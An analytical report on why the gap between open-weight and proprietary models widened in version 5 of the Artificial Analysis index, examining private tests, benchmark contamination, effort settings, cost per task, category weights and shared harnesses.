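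Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists 13 additional evaluations outside the index, including GDPval-AA and tests of legal work, medical reasoning and instruction following. A different selection of evaluations would have produced a different gap, and no formula can determine which selection is correct.

But if version 5 contains tests that open-weight models happen to be weak on, then by the same argument version 4.3 contained tests they happened to be strong on. Saying that the new index penalizes them describes the same fact as saying that the old one flattered them. Choosing between the two descriptions requires deciding which tests belong in a general measure of intelligence, and more data on Kimi won't settle that.

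Hsu's account of why open-weight models are weak on a test is compatible with the claim that the old index rated them too highly, even if the labs did nothing wrong. Suppose a lab had worked hard on everything that version 4.3 measured and neglected what it left out. Hsu would call that a matter of priorities, and Ramaswamy might call it training for the exam. The lab need not have copied any questions, and its model would really be good at office work and using a terminal. But its score would still have overstated its general ability, because readers would have taken the tested skills as a sample of all the others.

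### The benchmarker's dilemma

The day after version 5 came out, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, "Hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard." Hill-climbing means raising a model's score on a known measure through many small improvements. It is expensive, he explained, but labs know much more clearly how to do it than anyone knows how to create meaningful benchmarks at the frontier of AI. He also thinks people underestimate how hard independent evaluation is.

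Both sides of the dispute can use this. If labs are good at raising their scores on any test they can see, then high scores on familiar tests are suspect, and Artificial Analysis was right to replace those tests. But if nobody really knows how to build a meaningful test for frontier models, the replacements are suspect too. A new test has the clear advantage that labs have had less time to work on it, but that doesn't show that it measures the right thing.

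In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) had already objected in April to treating the gap as a single number, because doing so hides which capabilities the models cover. He named the Artificial Analysis index as the most popular benchmark for this purpose. He also wrote that open models would be in "perpetual catch-up" with closed ones.

The version 5 results illustrate his point. The 12-point gap doesn't show Kimi's strength in office work, just as the 3-point gap under version 4.3 didn't show its weakness in science.

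### Trusting a private test

Outsiders can't inspect most of the index. They can check Kimi's 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science by getting the 70 tasks and running them, but they have to trust Artificial Analysis and Cognition for Kimi's 25.5% on FrontierCode. Moonshot can't look through the failed FrontierCode tasks and argue that some of its solutions should have passed.

Hard tests often contain mistakes. Artificial Analysis revised ambiguous and wrong questions in AA-Omniscience for version 5, and CritPt has needed corrections too. Every developer who loses points on a bad question in a public test has a reason to find it and complain, but only a few people can check a private test, and they have less reason to look. Mistakes in a private test wouldn't necessarily hurt open-weight models more than others, but nobody without access to the questions could tell if they did.

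This matters most for FrontierCode, because it is private, new and worth 15% of the index. As 杨 points out, it also makes a maintainer's judgment central to the coding score. Maintainers differ about style and about how much code a change should touch, so somebody has to decide what counts as acceptable.

Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, makes those decisions together with the maintainers it works with. It could gain from a test of work that Devin does well, and it gets publicity whenever someone cites the results. It has less obvious reason to want open-weight models to do badly, because it has to pay for the model inside its agent and would benefit from a cheap, capable open-weight one. DeepSeek's good result on FrontierCode also counts against a bias toward proprietary models. Artificial Analysis provides some protection too, because it runs the tasks in its own harness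 instead of copying Cognition's scores.

Other test makers besides Cognition have business interests. Zapier, which keeps the scored AutomationBench tasks private, sells office automation. Artificial Analysis itself wrote AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience, which together make up 30% of the index, and it sells services to some of the labs it ranks. Pearl notes that Artificial Analysis is a private firm, not an academic institution or a standards body, and calls its influence impressive for such a young company. None of this shows that any score is wrong, but it does mean that readers of version 5 depend more on the honesty and care of a few companies than readers of earlier versions did.

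Private tests could also favor proprietary models. To test a proprietary model, Artificial Analysis has to send the questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could in principle record them. It can run a model with released weights on machines that the developer doesn't control. The mystery shopper policy reduces the risk, because a lab can't easily recognize test questions from an anonymous account, and the answers stay hidden. Recorded questions can't explain much of the 12-point gap, because Kimi was available only through Moonshot's own service in October and Moonshot had the same opportunity to record them. They could matter more for the 26-point gap to the models that people could already download, although there is no evidence that any lab has done this.

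Artificial Analysis has partly addressed this problem for AA-Omniscience by publishing a new set of sample questions, calibrated so that accuracy and hallucination rates match those on the private questions. Outsiders can run a model on the public questions and check whether the result agrees with the official one. If a model later does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, that would suggest it was trained on the public ones. A sample calibrated the same way for FrontierCode would answer much of the objection to that test.

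The trust problem is a good reason to be careful with the private scores, but it is a weaker explanation for the gap. Even excluding every private result, Kimi is still far behind on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science.

### What the two sides would have to show

Much of the argument depends on three factual questions. One is whether the gap widened because some questions are now hidden or because the tests are harder. If leaked questions had inflated the old scores, open-weight models should lose ground mainly on tests whose questions Artificial Analysis hid, and less on new public tests. If instead the gap widened because the new tests are harder, or cover subjects that these models are bad at, whether the questions are public shouldn't matter much.

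Another question is how much of the gap comes from how Artificial Analysis runs and weights the tests. The company reports that effort settings matter more in version 5 than they did in version 4.3. If the gap shrinks to a few points under other reasonable settings and weights, critics of the new index have a strong case. If it stays large under all of them, the critics would have to argue that nearly all of the new tests are unsuitable.

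The gap in points doesn't show whether open-weight models are further behind in time, because it can grow when the tests get harder even if the models stay the same. Mozilla's September report put the lag at about four months, using data from outside the index. If open-weight models still need about four months to match a proprietary model's score on the new tests, the 12-point gap may reflect the same lag on a different scale. A much longer lag would support Lambert's view that the old ranking was too generous.

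## Did secrecy or difficulty widen the gap?

The gap grew by 9 points when Artificial Analysis hid more of its questions, but hidden questions can account for at most about 3 of those points. More than half of the widening comes from tests that anyone can download. Harder tasks and neglected subjects explain more of it than hidden questions do. The leak argument is that open-weight models must have owed part of their old scores to questions they had already seen, but the wider gap doesn't prove this.

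### How a known test raises scores

Contamination can happen by accident. Somebody posts a test's questions and answers online, a developer's crawler collects the page along with billions of others, and a model trained on those pages learns to predict the answers. When it gets the same questions in the test, it can reproduce the answers without working them out.

Suppose a model can really solve a share p of the questions and has memorized the answers to a share c, spread evenly over the test. Its score is

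p + c(1 − p)

because memorizing only helps with questions it would otherwise get wrong. A model that can solve 40% and has memorized 20% scores 52%. On fresh questions of the same kind it would drop back to 40%.

The same leak helps weak models more. With c at 20%, a model that can solve 60% rises only to 68%, so a true gap of 20 points between the two models looks like 16. Leaks can narrow a gap even if every lab benefits from the same leak. But shrinking a 12-point gap to 3 this way would take a c of 75%, and then no model could score below 75% on a leaked test. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 52% on Humanity's Last Exam and 31% on GDP.pdf. So leaks could explain a drop that large only if Kimi benefited much more than Claude Opus 5.5 did.

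Version 5 removed or replaced public tests that made up 35% of v4.3. If leaks of those tests were the only reason the gap widened, they must have raised Kimi's average score on them by about 26 percentage points more than Opus's. That seems like a lot, especially since one of the tests was GDPval-AA, where judges compare finished documents and there is no single answer to memorize.

A developer who trains a model toward a test studies the public examples, produces thousands of similar tasks and rewards the model for completing them. The model gets better at these tasks and picks up habits that suit the format. Because it isn't trained on the actual questions, its score should hold up on hidden questions of the same kind but fall when the benchmark switches to another kind of task, even if those tasks are public.

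Almost any explanation could account for a fall in scores on a brand-new public test, since no lab has had time to prepare for it. A fall on hidden questions from a familiar test is more informative, because only contamination would be expected to cause it.

### The gap on private and public tests

The public 40% of version 5 includes HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, where Artificial Analysis found the gap widest. The next table splits the index-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

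| Tests | Weight in v4.3 | Gap in v4.3 | Weight in v5 | Gap in v5 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 55% | 1.3 | 40% | 6.3 | +5.0 |
| Private | 45% | 1.7 | 60% | 5.7 | +4.0 |
| Total | 100% | 3 | 100% | 12 | +9 |

These are estimates, and rounding could shift them by about a point. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* lists Opus at 1796 Elo and Kimi at 1672, a difference worth 0.9 index points. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Artificial Analysis ranks Kimi and Gemini 4 Carbon as the top two models and lists the third at 64.1%, so Opus scored at most 64.1%. The table uses an assumed 64% because Opus scored 66% in Moonshot's own test. The rest of the gap is assigned to AA-Omniscience.

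If Opus scored only 49% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the same as its predecessor Claude Opus 5, about 1.5 points would move from the public row to the private row under both versions. The growth column would not change, because the test had the same weight in both.

The gap grew more on the public tests, even though their share of the index shrank. Adjusted for weight, Opus's average lead over Kimi rose from about 2 percentage points to 16 on public tests, and from about 4 to 10 on private ones. If the leak argument were right, the gap should have grown more on the private tests.

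Secrecy can explain at most 3.1 of the 4 points of growth on the private tests. Those 3.1 points come from FrontierCode, the only test that raised the private share. The other 0.9 come from CritPt, whose answers were already private in v4.3. Secrecy may not explain all 3.1 points, because FrontierCode is also hard, and Google's proprietary Gemini 4 Argon does no better on it than Kimi.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's scores don't fit the leak argument either. It trails Opus by 18 percentage points on FrontierCode, the private one of the two new tests, and by 46 on Terminal-Bench-Science, the public one.

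Open-weight models had also done well on private tests earlier in the year. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reported that the model ranked second on AA-Briefcase, a new and fully private test, with an Elo of 1543 against 1574 for Claude Fable 5. In September, Artificial Analysis reported with v4.3 that the open-weight GLM-5.3 scored 62% on the hidden AutomationBench tasks, while GPT-6 Astra scored 69%. Leaked questions are unlikely to explain either result.

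### A check on leaked questions

The best way to detect contamination is to compare a model's results on published and hidden questions from the same test. The update to AA-Omniscience comes close to this comparison, because Artificial Analysis removed all 600 published questions from the original 6,000. The test subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, and its own scale runs from −100 to 100. A model that scored 20 on the hidden questions would have gained about 8 points overall by memorizing every published answer, and lost them in the update.

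Artificial Analysis reports that the median model lost 0.6 points. It also removed questions that had become too easy, which lowers scores even for models that memorized nothing. So the typical model probably gained very little from memorizing the published questions, unless the new ones were easy enough to hide the loss.

The average loss was 2 points, more than three times the median, so some models must have lost much more than the rest. Artificial Analysis doesn't name them. If most were open-weight, the leak argument would be considerably more plausible.

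AutomationBench would allow a more direct check because it has both public and hidden tasks. Artificial Analysis could run Opus and Kimi on both sets and see which model's score drops more on the hidden tasks.

### Training toward the terminal tests

Training toward a test is harder to rule out, and Kimi's results on terminal tasks look suspicious. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* reports that the model scored 85% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, close to the 89% that Artificial Analysis (2026) reported for Claude Opus 5. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which replaced it in September, Kimi K3 scored 13% and Opus 5 scored 49%. The gap grew from 4 percentage points to 36, although both editions are public.

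Moonshot may have trained K3 on tasks resembling the old edition. But the new edition is also harder, and Artificial Analysis switched harnesses at the same time, from Terminus 2 to mini-swe-agent. K3 may have worked badly in the new harness. It also did badly on Terminal-Bench-Science, which runs in mini-swe-agent.

K3.1 Pro then took first place on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in October. The table compares K3.1 Pro with K3 on the seven version 5 tests where both have full-effort results.

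| Test | Private | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | No | 13% | 67% | 55 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | No | 8% | 34% | 26 |
| HLE-Diamond | No | 27% | 37% | 10 |
| GDP.pdf | No | 22% | 31% | 9 |
| AutomationBench-AA | Yes | 58% | 73% | 15 |
| AA-Briefcase, rescaled | Yes | 50% | 59% | 9 |
| CritPt v2 hard subset | Yes | 41% | 45% | 5 |

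Using the index's weights, Kimi gained an average of 27 percentage points on the public tests and 8 on the private ones. The two terminal tests account for the entire difference, which could otherwise suggest training toward public tests. On HLE-Diamond and GDP.pdf, which are also public, Kimi gained about as much as on the private tests.

So Moonshot seems to have worked specifically on terminal tasks, or fixed a problem with the harness, soon after these tasks became K3's obvious weakness. The work helped on more than one test, because the score on scientific terminal tasks also quadrupled.

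Even if Moonshot did train toward Terminal-Bench 4.0, that can't explain why the gap widened in version 5. The test has the same weight in both versions, so any such training raised Kimi's score equally in both. It would mean that the 3-point gap and the 12-point gap are both too small.

### The odd result on Humanity's Last Exam

The result that best fits the leak argument comes from a public test. Opus 5.5 scored higher on HLE-Diamond than on the old Humanity's Last Exam, while Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 52% to 37% and Kimi K3 from 47% to 27%.

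If the cleaning had only removed questions whose official answer was wrong, it should have raised the score of a model that hadn't seen the answers, because such a model would almost never get those questions right. Going by Opus's improvement, Kimi K3.1 Pro should have risen to about 58%. A model that had memorized the old answers, including the wrong ones, would lose points where the authors corrected them.

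The 272 image questions can't explain all of the fall. Even if K3 had got every one of them wrong, its total score would mean it answered only 37% of the text questions correctly, 10 percentage points less than on the old exam. It probably got some of the image questions right, since it scored 81% on MMMU-Pro, a test of visual reasoning, so its score on the text questions was probably even lower.

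Memorization doesn't explain the fall very well either. HLE-Diamond comes from the same pool of published questions, so a model that had memorized the old exam should still know many of the answers. The new selection may be harder for Kimi. Its knowledge questions are probably not the main reason, because by the estimates above Kimi K3.1 Pro is only slightly behind Opus on the factual questions of AA-Omniscience.

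Comparing Kimi's scores on the rewritten and unchanged questions would help to settle this. If Kimi had memorized the old exam, it should do much worse on the rewritten ones.

### Why harder tests spread models apart

Good models all score near the top on an easy test, which leaves little room for a gap. Terminal-Bench 2.1 had reached that point by July, with K3 and Opus 5 both above 80%. K3 also scored 89% on AA-LCR, one of the tests that version 5 dropped.

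Long tasks widen the gap because errors compound. If a task takes 50 steps and a model has to get all of them right, its chance of success is q⁵⁰, where q is its chance of getting a single step right. Opus's 59% on Terminal-Bench-Science would correspond to a q of 98.9%, and Kimi's 34% to a q of 97.9%. A difference of one percentage point per step becomes a difference of 25 points over the whole task. On a five-step task, the same two models would score about 95% and 90%.

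The formula is too simple, because real agents can notice and fix their mistakes, but it shows how a small difference in reliability can look like a large difference in ability. Reliability can't be the whole explanation, because Kimi beats Opus on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where tasks are also long and strictly graded. The subject of the tasks must matter too, which fits Stephen Hsu's claim that Chinese labs have neglected science.

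The gap was already wider on hard tests in the spring, when little of the index was private. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), from the end of April, noted that open-weight models were still far behind on the hardest reasoning and coding tests. On Terminal-Bench Hard, a public test, the best of the three leading open-weight models scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 61%. On CritPt, whose solutions are private, the scores were 12% and 27%, also a gap of 15 percentage points.

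### Proprietary models fell too

If the old tests had flattered only open-weight models, proprietary models should have kept roughly the same distances from each other. They didn't.

| Model | Status | v4.3 | v5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Proprietary | 53 | 57 | +4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Proprietary | 58 | 58 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Proprietary | 51 | 44 | −7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Announced weights | 55 | 46 | −9 |
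| Kimi K3 | Released weights | 44 | about 31 | about −13 |

Astra and Opus 5 were 2 points apart under v4.3 and 13 under version 5. Artificial Analysis published Astra's 53 in its v4.3 announcement and Opus 5's version 5 score in *Claude Opus 5*. The new tests therefore widened the gap between these two proprietary models by 11 points, more than the 9 points they added to the open-weight gap. Openness can't explain that, and leaks could explain it only if Anthropic's model had benefited from them much more than OpenAI's.

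Kimi K3.1 Pro stayed close to Opus 5, leading it by 4 points before the change and 2 points after. Whether Kimi seems to have collapsed depends heavily on which proprietary model it is compared with, and the headline gap uses the one that did best.

Kimi K3's results are less favorable to open-weight models. K3 and Opus 5 both came out in July, but K3 seems to have lost nearly twice as many points. Its version 5 score of 31 is an estimate, because Artificial Analysis' *Kimi* gives no version 5 total for K3 at max effort. K3's seven known results add up to about 21 index points. AA-Omniscience should add about 7.5, based on what remains of the v4.3 total after the other results are subtracted. FrontierCode should add between 2 and 4.

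Moonshot's two models therefore lost more than the three proprietary ones. But five models from three labs are too few to separate the effect of openness from that of a single company's priorities.

### The gap through 2026

The history of the index provides a rough natural experiment because sometimes only the models changed and sometimes only the tests did.

| Date | Version | Best proprietary model | Best open-weight model | Gap |
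|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | v4.0 | GPT-5.2, 51 | GLM-4.7, 42 | 9 |
| April, at Kimi K2.6's debut | v4.0 | Three models, 57 | Kimi K2.6, 54 | 3 |
| April 30 | v4.0 | GPT-5.5, 60 | Kimi K2.6 and MiMo V2.5 Pro, 54 | 6 |
| July | v4.1 (18% private) | Claude Fable 5, 60 | Kimi K3, 57 | 3 |
| September 1 | v4.1.1 (18% private) | | | 3 |
| September, at v4.3's launch | v4.3 (45% private) | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, 53 | At least 44 | 9 or less |
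| October, before Kimi K3.1 Pro | v4.3.2 (45% private) | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | 46 | 12 |
| October 23 | v4.3.2 (45% private) | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 55 | 3 |
| October 27 | v5 (60% private) | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 | 12 |

The January scores come from DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns From Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*. The first April row comes from Open Source For You's *Kimi K2.6 Pushes Open-Weights AI To Within Three Points Of Frontier Models*. The July scores come from DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, and the September 1 figure comes from Mozilla.

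New models alone can move the gap a lot. Under v4.0, it fell from 9 points to 3, then rose to 6 when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro cut it by 9 points in a day. July's 3-point gap also depended on a new Kimi model whose weights Moonshot had announced but not yet released, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Without that model, the best open-weight model was GLM-5.2 with a score of 51, and the gap was 9 points.

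Artificial Analysis more than doubled the private share with v4.2 in September. If secrecy were decisive, this should have hurt open-weight models, but Moonshot ranked fifth among labs under v4.2 and Z.AI, which makes the GLM models, ranked sixth, both ahead of Google.

Comparing the same two models across versions shows the effect of the tests more clearly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol led Kimi K3 by 59 to 57 under v4.1 and by 47 to 44 under v4.3, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs GPT-5.6 Sol*. Between those versions, the share of the index made up of private tests rose from 18% to 45%, while the gap grew by only one point. Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public test, accounts for 2.7 of the 3 points under v4.3, because Sol scored 40% on it and K3 scored 13%. The two models were nearly tied on the rest of the index, half of which was private.

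The first large increase in secrecy, in version 4.2, barely changed the gap for this pair, but the gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro grew by 9 points when version 5 made a smaller increase. The difference seems to come from what the new tests covered. Version 4.2 added office work and long documents, where Kimi is strong, while version 5 added research science.

The effects of new tests and new models can't be fully separated, partly because the value of a point changes between versions of the index. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Terra* gives Claude Opus 5 a score of 63 under v4.1.1. The same model, unchanged, scored 51 under v4.3.2 and 44 under version 5. A 3-point gap among models scoring around 60 therefore isn't the same as a 3-point gap among models scoring around 45.

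Few models have scores under both the old and new versions of the index. On November 2, Raschka found Artificial Analysis pages for 87 of the models in his gallery, but only 15 had a version 5 total. It would take scores on the new tests for more of the older models to show whether open-weight models as a group fell further than proprietary models of the same age.

The tests and the models also influence each other. Artificial Analysis updates its tests as models improve, and labs can see the new tests while training their next models. Kimi K3.1 Pro did well on Terminal-Bench 4.0 a few weeks after that test joined the index, and the model may have been partly a response to the test.

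## How far do effort settings, cost and weights produce the gap?

The 12-point gap is between Claude Opus 5.5, which costs $10.04 per task, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which costs $3.68. Its size depends on this difference in cost, on how much each test counts, and on the software that runs the models. Most reasonable changes to these factors shrink the gap, typically to between 7 and 10 points, but few bring it back to 3.

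### Effort settings

Artificial Analysis ranks Opus by its score at max effort, 58. At low effort, it scores 35, 11 points below Kimi.

At a higher effort setting, a model reasons for longer and, on agentic tasks, can take more steps to test its work and fix mistakes. Artificial Analysis lets each reasoning model produce as many tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) as its developer allows, so the token limit isn't the same for every model.

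Extra checking helps more on long tasks because errors compound. If checking cuts the chance of a fatal mistake at each step from 2% to 1%, the chance of completing a 50-step task rises from 36% to 61%. Version 5 has more long, strictly graded tasks than v4.3, so a model that uses extra reasoning well has a larger lead over one that doesn't.

Version 5 also widened the gap between effort settings of the same model. The difference between Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores at low and max effort grew from 20 points under v4.3 to 29 under version 5, and GPT-6.1 Sol's grew from 10 to 20. Sonnet's 9-point increase matches the increase in the gap between Opus and Kimi, but openness can't explain it because both Sonnet scores come from the same weights.

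But if version 5 had only stretched the scale, all gaps should have grown by a similar factor. Sonnet's spread grew by about half and Sol's doubled. Stretching by those factors would have turned a 3-point gap into one of 4 to 6 points, so most of the increase in Kimi's gap needs another explanation.

Open-weight models seem to gain fewer points from extra effort. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3* gives that model's scores at the lowest and highest effort settings. Artificial Analysis also has a low-effort score for Kimi K3, whose max-effort score is the estimate from the previous section.

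| Model | Low effort | Max effort | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 | 58 | 23 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | about 35 | 55 | 20 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | about 31 | about 14 |
| GLM-5.3 | 23 | 32 | 9 |

Opus leads GLM-5.3, one of the best open-weight models, by 12 points when both are at low effort and by 26 when both are at max. More than half of the 26-point lead appears only at the higher effort settings.

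At max effort, GLM-5.3 costs $5.01 per task, about four times as much as Sol, so a small budget doesn't explain its lower score. It gets less from that spending, perhaps because a model can fix only the mistakes it detects.

Effort labels are also hard to compare between labs. Kimi K3 at low effort costs $2.37 per task, more than twice as much as Opus at low effort and nearly twice as much as Sol at max. Artificial Analysis lists Kimi K3.1 Pro without an effort label, while Surge AI's *DAYJOB* lists it at max. If Artificial Analysis used a lower setting, the real gap would be smaller than 12 points, but this seems unlikely because its results are close to Moonshot's own.

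At max effort, Opus's lead over Kimi on AA-Briefcase is worth 0.9 index points, and nearly all of it is due to the effort setting. At high effort, two settings lower, Artificial Analysis puts Opus 9 Elo points above Kimi, which would be worth less than 0.1 index points. The margin of error on each rating is about 10 Elo points.

### The gap at equal cost

Artificial Analysis calculates the cost per task by multiplying the tokens a model uses by their prices, dividing by the number of tasks in each test, and averaging the results using the index weights. The cheapest entry in the table below comes from Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3-Flash*.

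| Model and effort | Status | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | Proprietary | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra, max | Proprietary | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, max | Proprietary | 55 | $1.27 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open-weight | 46 | $3.68 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | Proprietary | 35 | $0.98 |
| GLM-5.3, max | Open-weight | 32 | $5.01 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, max | Open-weight | 28 | $0.58 |

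Sol is the best proprietary model in the table that costs no more than Kimi, and it leads Kimi by 9 points. Capping the budget at Kimi's cost therefore narrows the gap by 3 points. Kimi still has no price advantage, because Sol costs only about a third as much.

Kimi does much better when compared with Opus alone. Going from low to max effort multiplies Opus's cost by about 10, or roughly 3.4 doublings, and adds 23 points. If each doubling adds the same amount, about 7 points, Opus would score 48 at Kimi's cost per task and lead by only 2 points. Its true score would probably be somewhat higher, because gains from extra reasoning usually shrink as spending rises. Even so, much of Opus's 12-point lead comes from spending nearly three times as much per task as Kimi.

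GPT-6.1 Terra costs even less, at $0.96. It was among the ten highest-scoring models at launch, so it probably scores close to Kimi or higher, at about a quarter of Kimi's price.

Kimi K3.1 Pro wasn't especially cheap under the old index either. It cost $2.11 per task on v4.3.2, and its predecessor, K3, cost $2.00 at max effort. Artificial Analysis put Claude Opus 5 at $1.10 at low effort. Kimi K3.1 Pro is also slow, taking 38.6 minutes per task on version 5. A high-speed version cuts that to 16.3 minutes but costs $4.42.

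GLM-5.3's costs rose much more. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, GLM-5.3 cost $0.68 per task on the index in use when the model came out in August. On version 5, it costs more than seven times as much.

Part of the reason is that at every step, an agent's model receives the whole history of the task again, including files and the results of earlier commands. GLM-5.3 took in 10.3 billion tokens during the index run and wrote only 135 million. Its developer, Z.AI, charges $1.40 per million input tokens, with an 81% discount on text that its servers have recently processed and cached. Even if every input token had qualified for the discount, the input would have cost about $2,700, compared with about $600 for the output.

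The cache discount can therefore matter more than the advertised price. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 cost about 60% less per task than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The two models were one point apart, and OpenAI had just cut Luna's price by 80%. A key reason for the difference in cost was DeepSeek's cache discount of about 98%, compared with the usual 90%. Cached text costs 2% of the full price with a 98% discount and 19% with Z.AI's 81% discount.

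The table has no cost figure for the newer DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which ties with GLM-5.3 at 32 points. It is probably much cheaper than GLM-5.3 because it needs less computation for each token. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Reasoning, Max Effort) vs. Grok 4.5 (high)* lists it as having 16 billion active parameters (those used for any given token), while GLM-5.3 has 40 billion. But even if it cost well under a dollar, it would probably trail Terra by more than 10 points.

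Open-weight models weren't always cheaper, even over the summer. *deepseek v4 pro gets refreshed* noted in August that Luna had become cheaper per task than DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was nearly as capable.

So Sol and Terra remove price as a reason to choose Kimi K3.1 Pro, at least for customers who would use it through Moonshot's service. Price is still a reason to choose an open-weight model for simple work in large volumes. GLM-5.3-Flash costs 40% less than Terra, and a company that is happy with it may not need Terra's extra points.

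Published weights also give customers some protection against price changes. OpenAI alone sets Sol's price, but customers who dislike one provider's price for GLM-5.3 can switch to another of the 24 that Artificial Analysis lists, or run the model on their own servers. Competition from cheap open-weight models may also have led OpenAI to cut Luna's price by 80%.

### Other weights

The four categories count equally, so the 12-point gap is the average of the four category gaps. Within each category, tests count in proportion to their index weights. The numbers below are Opus's lead over Kimi in percentage points, with AA-Briefcase converted from Elo.

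| Category | Calculation | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Work | 0.6 × 6.2 (AA-Briefcase) − 0.2 × 3 (AutomationBench-AA) − 0.2 × 5 (GDP.pdf) | 2.1 |
| Coding | 0.6 × 20.5 (FrontierCode) − 0.4 × 3.2 (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | 11.0 |
| Science | 0.6 × 25 (Terminal-Bench-Science) + 0.4 × 16 (CritPt) | 21.4 |
| General | 0.6 × 1.8 (AA-Omniscience) + 0.4 × 31 (HLE-Diamond) | 13.5 |

Two of the inputs are estimates from the previous section. Opus is outside the top three on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Artificial Analysis lists the third-placed model at 64.1%, and the calculation assumes 64% for Opus. It attributes the rest of the 12 points to AA-Omniscience.

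With these four numbers, anyone can work out the gap for their own priorities.

| Weighting | Calculation | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Official | (2.1 + 11.0 + 21.4 + 13.5) / 4 | 12.0 |
| Knowledge Work 40%, the others 20% each | 0.4 × 2.1 + 0.2 × (11.0 + 21.4 + 13.5) | 10.0 |
| Equal weight for each of the nine tests | 89.3 / 9 | 9.9 |
| No science | (2.1 + 11.0 + 13.5) / 3 | 8.9 |
| Knowledge work and coding only | (2.1 + 11.0) / 2 | 6.6 |
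| Knowledge work only | 2.1 | 2.1 |

The 89.3 in the third row is the sum of Opus's leads on the nine tests, minus the three where Kimi leads. The second row uses version 5's tests but gives office work the same share it had in version 4.3.

The result doesn't depend on any single test, since removing any one of the nine and scaling up the rest still leaves a gap of 10 to 14 points. Changing only the category weights would bring the gap back to 3 points only if knowledge work made up about 93% of the index, assuming the other three categories split the rest equally.

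The figure for knowledge work and coding is the least certain, because it depends most on the assumed Terminal-Bench result. For every 5 percentage points that Opus's true score is below 64%, that gap would shrink by another point. At 49%, its predecessor's score, the gap would be 3 to 4 points. The no-science figure wouldn't change, because AA-Omniscience would offset the difference.

Comparing the same two models, Opus and Kimi, in every category also understates some gaps. In science, GPT-6 Astra scores higher than Opus and leads Kimi by about 28 points.

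The total also depends on how Artificial Analysis converts AA-Briefcase's Elo ratings. If it used a 1,000-point range, from 1000 to 2000, instead of the current 2,000-point range, Kimi's deficit on the test would grow from 0.9 to 1.9 index points. The company has said it may adjust the range as models improve.

The near-tie in knowledge work also depends on the choice of tests, and an index built from different office tasks could put Kimi much further behind than 2 points. Surge AI, which made GDP.pdf, has another leaderboard for professional work on which Opus scores 45.6% and Kimi 16.7%, even though Kimi beats Opus on GDP.pdf. Google's proprietary Gemini 4 Argon scores 16.1% there, so the leaderboard doesn't cleanly separate open-weight from proprietary models.

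### One harness for every model

Tests worth 65% of the index run in one of two shared harnesses, Stirrup or mini-swe-agent. This stops a lab from gaining points through better software around its model, but some models work better than others with unfamiliar software.

During training, a model gets used to particular tools and particular formats for commands and results. In another harness, it may write commands that don't run or waste steps working out how the harness behaves. In AA-Briefcase's version of Stirrup, for example, every command starts afresh, so a change of folder doesn't carry over to the next command. The instructions include a warning about this, but a model trained in an ordinary terminal, where the change would last, may still get it wrong.

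Results from early 2026 show how large the effect can be. Wizwand's *Command-line Interface Tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a page on a site that collects benchmark scores, lists results for older models in four setups. Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 52% and 58% in all four. Kimi K2.5 scored 49% in the JSON version of the Terminus 2 harness, 39% in the XML version (both are structured text formats), 27.5% in Qwen Code, and 9% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

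Opus's lead over Kimi therefore ranged from 8 to 45 percentage points, depending on the setup. A score of 9% from a model that can reach 49% on the same benchmark is a poor measure of its coding ability. The setup affected other open-weight models differently. GLM-4.7 did better with XML than with JSON, and MiniMax-M2.1 scored 10 points higher in Claude Code than in Terminus 2, so no single harness would have tested all of them fairly.

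Kimi K3.1 Pro evidently works well enough in mini-swe-agent, because it leads Terminal-Bench 4.0, which runs in that software. It is less certain that Kimi works well in Stirrup, which runs FrontierCode. If software better suited to Kimi raised its FrontierCode score by 10 percentage points and left Opus's score unchanged, the index gap would shrink by 1.5 points.

A shared harness is still a sensible choice for comparing models. But a company choosing a coding tool will use the model in one particular harness, and it can pick the combination of model and harness that works best.

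### What people use

Open-weight models look much stronger when judged by how much customers use them. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports figures from Vercel, a cloud company whose AI Gateway connects developers to models from many labs. In August, open-weight models processed 56% of the gateway's tokens, up from 13% in April, but received only 14% of the spending, while Anthropic received 64%.

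Those shares imply that customers paid nearly eight times as much for an average proprietary token as for an average open-weight one. Many evidently thought the proprietary models were worth the higher price for some of their work.

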